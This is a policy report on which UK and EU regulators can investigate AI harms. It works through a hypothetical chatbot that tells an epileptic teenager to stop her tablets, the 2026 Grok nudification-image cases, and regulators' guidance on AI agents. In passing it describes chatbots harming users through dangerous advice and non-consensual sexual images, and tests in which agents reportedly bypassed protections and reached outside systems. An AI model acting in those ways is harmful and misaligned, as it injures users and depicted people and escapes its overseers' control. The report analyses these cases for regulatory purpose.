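# AI harms that fall between regulators, and the investigative powers needed to reach them

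## What limits a regulator's reach

A regulator is a public body that enforces a particular set of laws, such as those on medicines, banking or broadcasting. Most rich countries have dozens of regulators, but few have one for artificial intelligence. When an AI product hurts someone, the investigation falls to whichever existing agency enforces a law that applies, and sometimes none does. People who study the problem disagree about what to do about it. Some would rely on the existing agencies and on general laws such as consumer protection. Others want a single regulator for AI. Still others want investigators with direct powers over frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. An agency needs a mandate, a way to get evidence, and a suitable order or penalty before it can act, and knowing this helps in comparing the proposals.

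A regulator's mandate is the conduct, firms and harms that its statute allows it to act on. *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability* (Sharma and Rozenshtein, 2024), a primer on the American agencies, gives the example of the Federal Communications Commission, which might have authority over AI in telecommunications but has none over AI in health care or finance. Even if its officials were quite sure that a medical chatbot was dangerous, they would have no power to act against it.

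Information-gathering power is legal authority to compel documents, data, answers, interviews, tests or access to premises and systems. It is especially important in AI because companies hold most of the relevant facts (training data, code, internal decisions) as trade secrets. An agency without this power depends on whistleblowers, who often lose their careers for speaking up, according to Sharma and Rozenshtein. The power is usually limited to the agency's mandate. An agency can sometimes demand enough information to determine whether a company falls under the law it enforces, but it cannot investigate conduct which that law doesn't cover.

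A regulator's reach also depends on what it can do once it has proven a case. It may warn, fine, negotiate a settlement or sue. It may also be able to act earlier through an interim order, a binding order to act or stop that is made before the investigation is finished. Most statutes that allow fines set a penalty cap, the highest fine the regulator can impose, often as a share of worldwide revenue. Suppose a breach earns a company G, the company puts the chance that the regulator proves it at p, and the fine would be F. On money alone, the fine deters only if p × F is larger than G. The cap limits F, and weak powers to gather evidence lower p, so a regulator that struggles to prove its cases has trouble deterring breaches even where the cap is high. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) includes this balance between the certainty and the severity of penalties among the factors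 that should shape any AI law.

Each condition can fail separately. A scope gap exists where no regulator's mandate covers the harmful conduct. An evidence gap exists where a regulator's mandate covers the conduct but it cannot obtain the proof it needs. A remedy gap exists where the regulator can prove a breach but has no order or penalty that would stop or deter it.

### One chatbot and five regulators

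A hypothetical company in Britain runs a standalone chatbot, which people use on its own and not as part of a social network or search engine. The chatbot answers without searching the web, cannot produce pornography, and does not let users share anything with each other. The company markets it as a friendly companion for everyday questions. A fifteen-year-old with epilepsy complains to the chatbot that her tablets make her tired, and over several evenings it tells her that she can safely stop taking them. She stops and has a seizure. The company keeps the whole conversation, including what she wrote about her health.

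She is an ordinary user. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) puts the proportion of adults using them lower, at two-thirds.

Ofcom, the online safety regulator, cannot use its powers to demand information or impose fines in the companion chatbot case, because the chatbot falls outside the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act requires the services it covers to protect under-18s from harmful material, but *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, describes a law that applies to services where users post and share content. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that a chatbot is not covered if it lets people interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornographic content. The companion chatbot meets all three conditions. Ofcom faced the same limit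 in 2026 with the standalone version of the chatbot Grok.

The government has begun to close this gap. According to the culture department's announcement *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (DCMS, 2026), ministers took a power in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to bring more chatbots under the Online Safety Act, and a consultation on how to use it runs until 26 January 2027. The power concerns illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material or encouragement to suicide. Bad advice about epilepsy tablets is dangerous but would not ordinarily be a crime, so the girl's case could stay outside Ofcom's mandate even after the new rules arrive.

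The data protection regulator is better placed to act on at least part of the case. Its mandate covers what the company does with personal data, and a child's health information is among the most sensitive kinds. It can demand the company's records, order deletion or impose a fine. It meets all the conditions for dealing with how the conversation was stored, but not for dealing with the advice. The company could fix every fault in its data handling while the chatbot kept giving other teenagers the same advice. A hasty deletion order might even destroy the best record of what the chatbot told this teenager. The family can't easily find out what happened through their own data rights either. Smakman (2025), in *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms*, argues that these rights give users general information on how a company processes their data, but no account of how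 the assistant operated in a specific case.

Consumer law reaches further because it covers how a business treats its customers, whatever the business sells. National Academies' *Health Care Artificial Intelligence* explains that the United States' ban on unfair and deceptive practices can extend to misleading health claims, statements about how well software performs, and promises about privacy. British consumer law is broadly similar. If the company had advertised its chatbot as safe for teenagers, a consumer regulator would have a mandate to test that claim. But one conversation establishes only one bad answer. To show that the advertisement misled people, the regulator would want to know how often the chatbot gives such answers, to whom, and whether the company knew. It would face an evidence gap, because the answers vary from one attempt to the next and the company may have replaced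 the model since, making it hard to prove what the old one did. If the company had made no claim about safety or health, the regulator's mandate would also be open to dispute.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices, including software, but whether software counts as a device depends on what its maker intends it for. The agency wrote in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) that general-purpose models are unlikely to qualify if their developers make no medical claims. Smakman thinks the same of an assistant sold for "wellbeing or emotional support". The chatbot therefore probably falls outside MHRA's mandate too, even though it did what most people would call giving medical advice.

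If the company had sold the chatbot as a medicines adviser, the MHRA would have a mandate, but its sanctions might be too weak. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, a group of outside experts that advises the agency, recommended in September 2026 that manufacturers who break the rules should face financial penalties, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. This suggests that the commission thought the existing sanctions were inadequate. *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations, though accepting a recommendation does not by itself give the agency a new power.

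Of the five regulators, the financial regulator has the clearest gap in scope. Financial supervisors tend to have strong powers to question firms and restrict their business, but they cannot use them here because the company does not lend, insure, invest or advise on money. If an insurer bought the transcript and used it to refuse the girl a policy, the regulator could investigate the insurer, but still not the advice.

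The agency with the surest case, then, is the one for data protection, and its case concerns the lesser of the two harms.

### Overlap and lack of capacity

Some failures that look like gaps between regulators are caused by overlapping mandates. Suppose the company had also promised that conversations stay private, and had then used them to train its next model. The consumer regulator could treat the promise as misleading, and the data protection regulator could treat the training as unlawful use of personal data. If each expects the other to take the case, neither will. A new statute that gave another agency responsibility for the same conduct would probably make things worse. The two regulators need to agree on who leads.

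Overlap between regulators can be useful. Sharma and Rozenshtein expect agencies that share information to oversee AI more completely than any one of them could alone. But companies may face the same questions twice. Respondents to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026) complained of both duplication and fragmented oversight.

An agency can also lack capacity, meaning that it has the legal authority to act but not the people or money to use it. Sharma and Rozenshtein describe many American agencies as chronically underfunded and unable to match what technology companies pay. They call the result "gaps in regulatory oversight", which is reasonable in ordinary English but blurs the distinction between a lack of capacity and a gap in the law. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) distinguishes coverage from capability,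 and counts both powers and resources as capability. Powers and resources are worth separating too, because an agency gets its powers from a statute and its staff from a budget.

A rough way to tell whether money is what limits an agency is to ask whether it could have acted with twice the budget. Ofcom still could not help the girl with epilepsy, but the consumer regulator might be able to do a lot, because putting thousands of test questions to a public chatbot takes engineers and time but no new law. Some of the apparent evidence gap in her case could be a shortage of staff.

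### Systems that change after release

An adaptive AI system is one whose behaviour changes after release. Its maker may update it, for instance by replacing the model. The system may also adjust its manner to a particular user, remember what that user told it earlier, or gain tools such as web search or the ability to operate other software. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that advises on law reform in England and Wales, treats adaptiveness, together with autonomy, as a source of legal problems in its own right.

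Older statutes tend to attach duties to something fixed, often a physical product. Jones Day's *Product Regulation and Metrology Bill Receives Royal Assent* (2025) notes that Britain's newest product safety act still defines a product as a tangible item, while allowing rules about intangible components such as software. Under that definition, ministers could write rules for a chatbot inside a talking doll but not for the same chatbot on a website.

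Medical device law covers pure software, but it is poorly suited to software that changes often. The National Commission, in a passage quoted by HTN, found that regulators had mostly built current approaches for products that change little, so that a single assessment could be trusted. Frequent updates make such an assessment out of date. MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*, which came out of a workshop on medical products built on language models, notes that the manufacturer's intent does not always determine what the model produces. That is a problem for a mandate that depends on intent. The companion chatbot, for example, gave advice on epilepsy even though its makers never meant it to.

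A change in features can also move a product across a legal boundary. The law firm Burges Salmon points this out in its commentary on the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology enabled products*, guidance on tools that listen to a consultation and write up the notes. Such a tool may fall outside the device rules at launch and come under them later, when the maker adds a feature. The online safety rules work the same way. The invented company's chatbot comes within Ofcom's mandate when the company switches on live web search, and would presumably leave it if the company switched search off again. Because the mandate depends on features, the company has some say in who regulates it, even though the danger to the girl is much the same with or without search.

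Laws about published content face a different obstacle when applied to chatbots. Other people can see and report a public post, but DCMS observes that chatbots talk to one person in private, often for hours, which makes harm hard for parents and regulators to find. Because of memory and personalisation, another user may never get the same answer.

Laws that regulate named professions can't be enforced against a chatbot, because it isn't a member of any profession. A professional body could end the career of a doctor who told the girl to stop her tablets. The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the regulators of Britain's health professions, points out that AI entities "are not professionally regulated individuals", and leaves open who would answer for a bad recommendation.

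The MHRA received 761 responses to its call for evidence, and a recurring complaint was that a framework for static devices does not suit adaptive systems. Yet most of the health professionals, care providers and companies who replied wanted "significant reform", not a "complete overhaul". Patients and the public split almost evenly between the two, 34% to 35%. Respondents chose to write in, so the percentages are weak evidence of wider opinion, but the professionals evidently thought the old framework worth keeping. Redrawing product categories may not fix it. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) concludes that the risks come from the underlying technology and the design, whether the seller calls the product a companion, a therapy bot or a general assistant. Separate rules for each label would repeat the problem of the companion chatbot, which stayed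 outside the MHRA's reach because of its label.

### Consumer harms and large-scale risks

The girl's seizure is a consumer harm because it happened to an identifiable person using a product on the market. Much of the debate about frontier developers concerns other harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or a model escaping its developer's control. Curl and Rozenshtein sort AI harms into six groups, separating security threats from privacy and psychological harms. They warn that the groups overlap and omit some harms. The epilepsy case supports this warning, since a physical injury from bad advice has no obvious place among the six.

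Consumer harms and large-scale disasters call for different evidence and different timing. Consumer harms recur, so a regulator can find the pattern in complaints, and an order to change the product protects later users even though it comes too late for the first. The regulator needs conversation logs, complaints and marketing plans as evidence, and in urgent cases it needs the power to make interim orders, such as one that stops a chatbot from answering questions about medication. A large-scale disaster might happen only once, with no complaints beforehand, and harm people who had never used the product. A fine afterwards would be close to pointless. The danger could also arise from internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company, whether or not the model is later released. An investigator would therefore need to test the model and question staff early, perhaps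 before the company had broken any rule.

A power to demand a developer's test results could serve both consumer protection and national security, because the model inside a companion app may be the same one that worries the security services. But it would be of limited use for either purpose. Testing a model's knowledge of pathogens does not show how it responds to teenagers with epilepsy, and a consumer agency's authority over goods and services on sale may not extend to a model the company has never offered to anyone.

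## The Grok image investigations of 2026

In January and February 2026, regulators in several countries opened cases about Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Because the cases share one set of facts, it is possible to compare how far each regulator's laws reach. People could use Grok through its account on Musk's social network X, where it replied to their posts, or as a standalone service.

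Grok would alter photographs of real people on request. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* dates the first reports of misuse to late 2025, when users were getting Grok to remove the clothes from pictures of women and children. Many of the resulting images were posted directly on X. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a figure from the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images generated by Grok and spread by X.

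X's first public response put the responsibility on users. The company warned at the start of January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The regulators were more interested in what the companies had done.

### Regulators open their cases

In November 2025, more than 30 MPs and peers wrote to Ofcom to ask for an urgent investigation of X, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom launches formal investigation*. Ofcom contacted X about the Grok images on Monday 5 January 2026 and gave it until that Friday to explain how it was protecting users in Britain. X met the deadline, and xAI replied the same day.

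On 12 January Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation into X under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom does not tell platforms which posts to remove, so the case concerns X's systems. Ofcom wanted to know whether X had assessed the risk that people in Britain would see illegal content, and whether its age checks kept children away from pornography. It also wanted to know whether X had taken proper steps to keep out child sexual abuse material and intimate images of people who had not consented, and had removed them quickly once it knew about them.

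A platform must also update its risk assessment before it makes a significant change to its service, a duty that matters especially for adaptive AI systems. Giving a chatbot that posts in public the ability to undress people in photographs looks like a significant change, though Ofcom has not ruled on this.

By 15 January, X had told Ofcom that it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom welcomed this but kept its investigation open. *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, attributes the change to mounting pressure from several regulators. One of them, California's Department of Justice, opened an inquiry soon after Ofcom did.

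Indonesia and Malaysia went further in January and blocked Grok. A national block stops every ordinary use of the chatbot as well as the abuse. Ofcom would have to ask a court to order one, and the legal test is strict.

The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. On 3 February the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, opened formal investigations into X and xAI. Ofcom announced the same day that it was not investigating xAI.

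### One image in two places

Ofcom's reason was the scope of the Online Safety Act. Ofcom (2026) repeated that the Act covers a chatbot if it lets users share content with each other, searches several websites or databases, or can generate pornography. The standalone Grok service met at least the last condition, because xAI's terms allowed users to make pornography with it. Most of the Act still did not apply, because the Act does not cover everything that a covered service produces. Part 3, which contains the duties on illegal content and children's safety, applies only to content that users share with each other or encounter through search. Part 5 applies to pornography that a service publishes itself, and essentially requires an effective age check.

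Suppose a man asks Grok to undress a colleague in a photograph. If he does this on X, the Grok account posts the result as a reply that other people can see. Ofcom treats the picture as content on a social network, just as it would if a person had made it with editing software. X has to assess the risk of such pictures, take proportionate steps to prevent users from encountering them, and take them down swiftly when it learns of them. Ofcom can investigate a failure to do any of these things.

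Suppose he makes the same request in the standalone service. No other user can encounter the picture there, and Grok did not search the web to make it, so the Part 3 duties don't apply. If the picture is pornographic, xAI has to check that the man is an adult, which he is. That check protects children from seeing the picture, but it doesn't protect the woman in it.

Ofcom therefore concluded that it was "currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images" by standalone Grok. It continued to demand answers from xAI about the service's risks, and considered whether to investigate its age checks. The Digital Policy Alert (2026) timeline of the case overstates the decision when it records that Ofcom found xAI to be outside its jurisdiction. Ofcom's mandate covered xAI's age checks, but not the image creation that had caused the scandal. In a similar earlier case, Ofcom had fined the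 operator of an AI "nudification" website, which undressed people in photographs, for weak age checks.

If the man saves the picture from standalone Grok and posts it on X, the Act covers it again, but the duties then fall on X because he shared it there. Part 3 does not require xAI to refuse his original request.

Standalone Grok could also search the web, but this did not bring the pictures it generated under Part 3. In *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, Rei-Anderson (2026) finds that "search content" means what a person may encounter in search results, which the Act defines as content presented in response to a search request "made by the user". A picture that Grok has generated is not a search result. Even a web page that Grok looked up might not count if the chatbot decided to search without being asked. A company that switches on search can thus bring its chatbot under the Act while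 most of what the chatbot generates stays outside.

There is also some doubt about whether the Act covers private conversations with a chatbot inside a social network. Services such as Character.AI let people build chatbots for others to use, and in an open letter to providers in November 2024, Ofcom treated anything those chatbots produced as user-generated content. Rei-Anderson thinks this is questionable, because section 55 of the Act limits the term to content that another user may encounter, and a private chat with a bot has no other user in it. Ofcom's statement of February 2026 is closer to Rei-Anderson's reading, since it puts one-to-one exchanges with a chatbot outside Part 3 unless they involve search or sharing. On that reading, Ofcom could act on a picture that Grok posted in a public reply on X, but probably not on the same picture in a private Grok chat there.

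British criminal law already prohibited sharing an intimate image without consent and possessing a sexual image of a child, even an artificial one. Since 6 February 2026 it has also been a crime to create an intimate image of someone without consent, or to ask for one. The man now commits an offence wherever he uses Grok. But any case the police bring would be against him, and would not settle what the company should have done.

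### What the data protection inquiry could reach

A photograph of an identifiable woman is personal data, and Grok processes that data when it edits the photograph to undress her. This is true whether Grok is used on X or elsewhere, and whether or not anyone else sees the result. The ICO can therefore investigate both X and xAI in either case, under the inquiry it has announced (ICO, 2026).

The ICO can also look further back than Ofcom, whose case concerns what X did about the risk of illegal pictures on its platform. The ICO plans to examine how the companies developed and deployed Grok, including their legal basis for using people's data, their technical design choices and the safeguards they applied to the model. It can use its power to demand information to make xAI explain why its image tool would produce undressed images of strangers at all.

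Data protection law fits the Grok images much better than the bad advice in the epilepsy case, which it could not reach. With the images, the misuse of the photograph is itself the injury. Macfarlanes' *X marks the spot*, another law firm's commentary, calls the ICO's investigation "arguably the more straightforward regulatory path", which seems right as far as scope goes.

Sexual images of invented children made in standalone Grok could still fall outside the reach of both British regulators. A request for one involves no real child's photograph, so although possessing the result is a crime, it is hard to say whose data the company has misused. Vergnolle mentions accusations that xAI trained Grok on child sexual abuse material, in which real children would appear. If these were proved, the ICO might be able to act over the training data, but proving them would take evidence from inside the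 company.

Ofcom and the ICO both have a mandate over pictures on X, so the problem there is overlap. The ICO says it is working with Ofcom through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a standing arrangement between British regulators of digital services.

### The European case and the chatbot missing from X's reports

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify, analyse and reduce the risks their services create. X has published three annual reports under this duty. Vergnolle found that none of them mentions Grok as a risk, although X had built the chatbot into its platform.

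Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and found that xAI's chatbot comes in three variants. On this analysis, each is either part of X's own service or a system related to it, so X should have included Grok in its reports, though X might say that Grok is a separate product from a separate company. If the Commission agrees with Vergnolle, European law would reach further than Part 3 of the British Act, because the duty to assess risks would depend on the connection between the services rather than on where a particular picture appeared. Vergnolle wants the Commission to rule that platforms cannot leave out integrated services as they please.

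The reports also had a problem that including Grok might not have solved, because they treated the protection of minors mainly as a matter of checking users' ages and controlling children's access to the platform. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". A company that focuses on children as users may overlook the children shown in images. The age-check duty in the British Act has the same weakness.

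Vergnolle adds that, according to internal documents, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of the year. The user figure comes from a marketing firm and may be far off, but even with a large error, the team would be very small for the number of users. All this comes from an opinion article about a study not yet published, and the Commission may read the law differently.

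### Where the cases stand

Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information within about a week of opening its case. In February it announced a behavioural audit, in which its researchers would examine X, and Grok on X, using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. The next substantial news came on 14 October.

The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), which draws on Reuters, reported that the investigation had entered a new phase in which Ofcom would decide whether X had met its duties. Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), more cautiously states that Ofcom was still gathering evidence and examining whether it had reasonable grounds to believe that X had broken the law. If Ofcom finds such grounds, it must issue a provisional notice and hear X's response before deciding. In October it had not issued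 the notice. It said it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year, but had not done so by the start of December.

In October, Ofcom narrowed its investigation to X's duties on illegal content and set aside those on protecting children from harmful content, which should let it finish sooner. Its evidence had shown that, in certain conditions, accounts with no proof of age could open pornography that X was supposed to restrict to adults. This fault was not directly connected to the reports about Grok. X fixed it when Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom made no finding, though it may return to the subject.

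Six days later Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs that X was a good early example of a company that had changed. He described Ofcom's purpose as changing behaviour, not just collecting fines (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). The repaired age checks support his view of X, as do its faster reviews of reports about hate and terrorist content, a separate matter on which X gave Ofcom commitments in May. But Reuters found that Grok would still produce sexualised pictures of people after X's changes, even when the user said the people pictured had not consented.

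The Commission had not decided its case by 3 December, when Vergnolle was still urging it to act. The ICO said in February that it had not reached a view and would not comment while it investigated, and no outcome has become public since. Macfarlanes listed the California inquiry as under way in February. Eleven months after Ofcom first contacted X, none of Ofcom, the ICO and the Commission had announced a finding that X or xAI broke the law, even in Ofcom's case on X, where the mandate was never seriously in doubt.

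### The power to close the gap

The British government responded to the limit on Ofcom's mandate within two weeks. On 16 February it said it would move quickly to bring chatbot providers under the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026). It chose to do this through a bill already before Parliament, which CMS identifies as the Crime and Policing Bill. Amendment 429A to that bill would give ministers broad powers to amend the Act by secondary legislation, meaning rules that ministers make under an existing Act without Parliament having to pass a new one. In *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*, Stephenson Harwood expected the government to use the power to strengthen regulation of AI-generated content considerably.

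The bill became the Crime and Policing Act 2026, but the power has no effect until ministers use it. On 8 December DCMS opened the consultation on how they should use it, including which services the rules should cover and what those services should have to do. The services under consideration range from image, video and audio generators to tools that act on a user's behalf. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to lay regulations before Parliament later that year.

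Rei-Anderson had warned in February against simply extending the Act. Its duties on illegal content require a platform to consider how easily, quickly and widely material may spread, but a picture on one person's screen has not spread. The Act also refers to the risks of "algorithms", a word it uses 22 times without defining. In context the word seems to mean the systems that choose what people see in a feed, and it is unclear whether a court would extend it to a language model. A chatbot provider could therefore be covered by the Act without clearly knowing what it has to do.

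The December proposals would partly address this. As DCMS describes them, a provider would have to assess how likely its service is to *produce* illegal content, and then make that less likely. In the example of the man and his colleague, that duty would apply to xAI when he typed his request, whether or not he shared the result.

Other parts of the objection are harder to answer with a change of wording. Chatbot output is unpredictable, so the methods that platforms use to assess the risk of posts may not work on it. A site such as Hugging Face, which lets people download AI models, might have to examine every model it hosts. Providers might start reading users' private conversations to be sure they were meeting their duties. Rei-Anderson would rather the government considered existing routes, including privacy law, before rushing to extend the Act. The ICO's investigation tests that advice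 but has not yet produced a result.

### The time to a binding rule

Ofcom's first contact with X is a more certain starting date than the first reports, which appeared sometime in late 2025. Counting from that contact slightly understates each delay.

| Measure | Date | Time since 5 January 2026 | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia | January 2026 | Less than four weeks | All use of Grok in those countries |
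| British offence of creating or requesting an intimate image without consent | 6 February 2026 | 32 days | The person who makes or requests the image |
| EU ban on AI nudification tools | Start of December 2026 | About eleven months | AI tools that undress people |
| British duties on illegal content for standalone chatbots | Regulations due in 2027 | More than a year | Companies that provide chatbots |

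Ministers brought the British offence into force quickly because Parliament had already legislated for it in 2025. The duties on companies have taken far longer. Ministers promised in February to move fast, but took almost ten months to start asking how to use their new power.

X changed Grok within ten days of hearing from Ofcom, before any of the new laws took effect. However, the change was incomplete, and no order required X to keep it.

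Vergnolle doubts that new rules are the best response, and asks whether Europe should instead enforce its existing rules more vigorously. This is persuasive for the pictures on X, because the Digital Services Act and the Online Safety Act both applied from the beginning and only a decision is missing. It is less persuasive for standalone Grok in Britain, where Ofcom had no duty on illegal images to enforce. The new regulations would create one, but presumably only from the day they take effect, so Ofcom is likely to remain unable to act on pictures that people made with standalone Grok in January 2026.

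## The case for existing agencies and general laws

Many regulators, and some governments, share Vergnolle's preference for enforcing existing rules. They hold that most AI harms fall under laws that never mention AI. Consumer law prohibits companies from misleading customers, through a salesman or a chatbot. Data protection law applies to anyone who handles personal data, whether or not they use a language model. On this view, governments should focus on enforcement and amend a statute only when a case reveals a gap in it.

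Four British regulators took this position on 30 October 2026 in a joint statement, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). They were the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer law, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the ICO and Ofcom. The statement sets out how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which carry out tasks for a consumer, such as booking a trip or paying a bill. According to a line from the statement that KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents* takes from press coverage, an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it".

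The American administration also wants few new rules, though for different reasons. President Donald Trump told foreign leaders in November 2026 that the "bad elements" of AI need careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The British regulators were promising to enforce the laws they have, whereas a government that dislikes regulation may not want much enforcement either.

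### Duties that do not depend on the technology

General laws apply broadly because they regulate what a business does. The CMA's guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* tells companies that "if an AI agent does something illegal, you will be responsible". The usual penalties also apply. The law firm Reed Smith's commentary *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* notes that a company whose agent misleads customers could face a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

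Another law firm, Cooley (2026), reads the CMA's guidance as putting responsibility on the business that deploys the agent, not the company that designed or trained the underlying model. This helps customers, who can complain to the business without knowing whose model it uses. But it makes an investigator's job harder, because a business that rents its model may not know why the agent misled anyone, and the company that could explain is not the one accused.

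In March 2026 the same four regulators published the DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI*, which they describe as a contribution to debate, not policy. Its example is a large retailer whose AI assistant recommends products, applies discounts, books deliveries and issues refunds within preset limits. If the assistant decides by itself which customers to offer credit, data protection law may require meaningful human involvement. If it recommends store credit or insurance, the retailer may need the FCA's authorisation. The CMA could take an interest if the assistant hindered refunds or steered customers away from rivals' offers.

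The paper's case for including Ofcom is weaker. It suggests that the assistant might count as a search service if it collected prices from other retailers' websites, but the assistant in the paper deals only with the shop's own catalogue. Even so, three regulators have a plausible mandate, which is a good result for laws that Parliament did not write with agents in mind.

Financial regulation can also extend to companies that have never thought of themselves as financial. On 24 November, FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addressed technology providers and social media platforms alongside the firms that the FCA already supervises. According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), technology companies could come under financial regulation as their products gain the ability to arrange borrowing, facilitate payments or take investment decisions for consumers.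 Even the companion chatbot from the epilepsy case would probably come within the FCA's mandate if the company let it arrange loans. (Whether a chatbot that merely talks about money is giving regulated advice is disputed.)

Supporters also point to sector regulators' expertise. Cristina Luna-Esteban, a director at Ofcom, told an event in Parliament that the risks of AI vary significantly between sectors and that Ofcom would use its existing powers where necessary, according to DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI*. Judging whether a chatbot's advice on medicines was dangerous takes different expertise from judging its advice on a mortgage. British policy follows this reasoning. In *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*, the technology and business departments (DSIT and DBT) asked 19 regulators each to publish an AI plan and report on it every year. However, the plans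 are about supporting safe innovation, which a regulator could do without investigating anyone.

In the American debate, Sharma and Rozenshtein add some advantages of agencies over courts. A person who sues must show a concrete injury, while an agency can act on a risk before anyone has been hurt. An agency can also repeal its own rules when the technology changes. They think a single AI agency would have serious drawbacks, and in 2024 they saw no short- or medium-term prospect of the United States creating one.

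Setting up a new agency would also take time. The British government proposed its online safety law in April 2019, Parliament passed it in October 2023, and the first duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025. This took almost six years even though the regulator already existed, and a new one would have had to hire staff and write procedures from scratch. But an existing mandate doesn't guarantee speed either, as the unfinished Grok cases show.

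A recent example shows how existing law can be applied to frontier developers. On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The enquiries concerned tests in which agents had reportedly bypassed protections and reached outside systems. *AI agents* (Neely, 2026) quotes an ICO director as saying that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO also said that ten of the largest developers had changed, or promised to change, how they protect personal data.

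As Neely points out, these were enquiries and commitments, and the ICO had found nobody in breach. In the same announcement, the ICO acknowledged that the way companies train these models makes it technically difficult to comply with data protection law, and said it was raising the limits of that law with the government.

### How the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum works

Relying on many agencies requires a way to stop them from duplicating work or leaving it to each other. For digital services in Britain, this is the job of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The CMA, the ICO and Ofcom founded it in 2020, and the FCA became a full member in April 2021.

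Under the DRCF's *Terms of Reference* (2022), the forum's four chief executives meet every quarter, elect one of themselves as chair for a year and agree an annual plan of work. A core team runs the projects with experts lent by the members, who split the costs equally. The chief executives should make all decisions unanimously, but those decisions cannot direct or compel a member. Any member can leave by giving notice of three months or until the end of the current annual plan, whichever is longer.

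The forum has no legal personality, so it can't fine a company or demand a document in its own name. DRCF's *Call for Views* (2025), which sought opinions on AI agents in October 2025, said that any response would count as sent to each of the four regulators. The DRCF says its voluntary status is an advantage because it lets members respond quickly to new technology. This is fair for joint research and guidance, which need no permission from Parliament. Voluntary status would be less helpful if two members seriously disagreed about which of them should lead a case, because nobody could settle the matter for them.

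The law also restricts what the members can tell each other. Part 9 of the Enterprise Act 2002 generally bans disclosing information that a public authority obtained about a business through its work under certain statutes. Under exceptions known as gateways, an authority may share the information if the business consents, if sharing helps the authority carry out its own functions, or if it helps another body carry out functions under a listed statute. Before sharing anything, the authority must consider the harm that disclosure might do to the business's legitimate interests.

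In 2021 data protection law was missing from that list. The DRCF's founding members complained to the government about this in *Embedding coherence and cooperation in the fabric of digital regulators*. The CMA and Ofcom could use the list to help each other but not the ICO. A separate rule in the Data Protection Act 2018 lifted most restrictions on sending the ICO what it needed, so the arrangement was uneven but still allowed information to reach the ICO. The members had also signed memoranda of understanding, published agreements on how they work together, but these do not change what the law lets them share.

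Parliament has since fixed the omission by adding the main data protection statutes to the list, through section 109 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* (2024). If the CMA obtained the companion chatbot company's internal tests while investigating an advertisement, it could use this gateway to pass them to the ICO for a case about personal data.

In 2021 the members also complained that the gateways generally exist to help one regulator do its own job and do not provide for joint work, which a longer list does not change. The members suggested that the government consider legal duties to consult one another and to cooperate, as in finance, where the FCA and the regulator of banks' soundness must by law coordinate their work. Such duties would at least still apply after a change of chief executive.

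### The forum's warnings about AI agents

The March paper's main legal claim is that AI agents "do not fall outside existing UK regimes". It expresses less confidence that people can tell who has broken the rules. When agents from several companies pass data and instructions to each other, a mistake by one can spread, and a customer may not know which company to complain to. One agent might compare products, accept the terms, pay and share the customer's data within moments, so that the customer never sees these as separate decisions. The paper recommends that companies log which agent did what and set points at which an agent must ask a person for permission.

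Some respondents to the forum's call for views wanted the regulators to also examine the responsibilities of companies further up the supply chain, which build the underlying models. This would supplement the CMA's approach, which starts with the deployer.

In April the forum published a blog post on the same subject. MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026), a news service's summary, reports that autonomous systems are blurring liability, consent and user control faster than oversight frameworks can adapt. This is in tension with the claim that existing law is enough. Both can be true only if the law can apply to these systems without working well, and for a customer with an unexplained payment, how well it works matters more than whether it applies.

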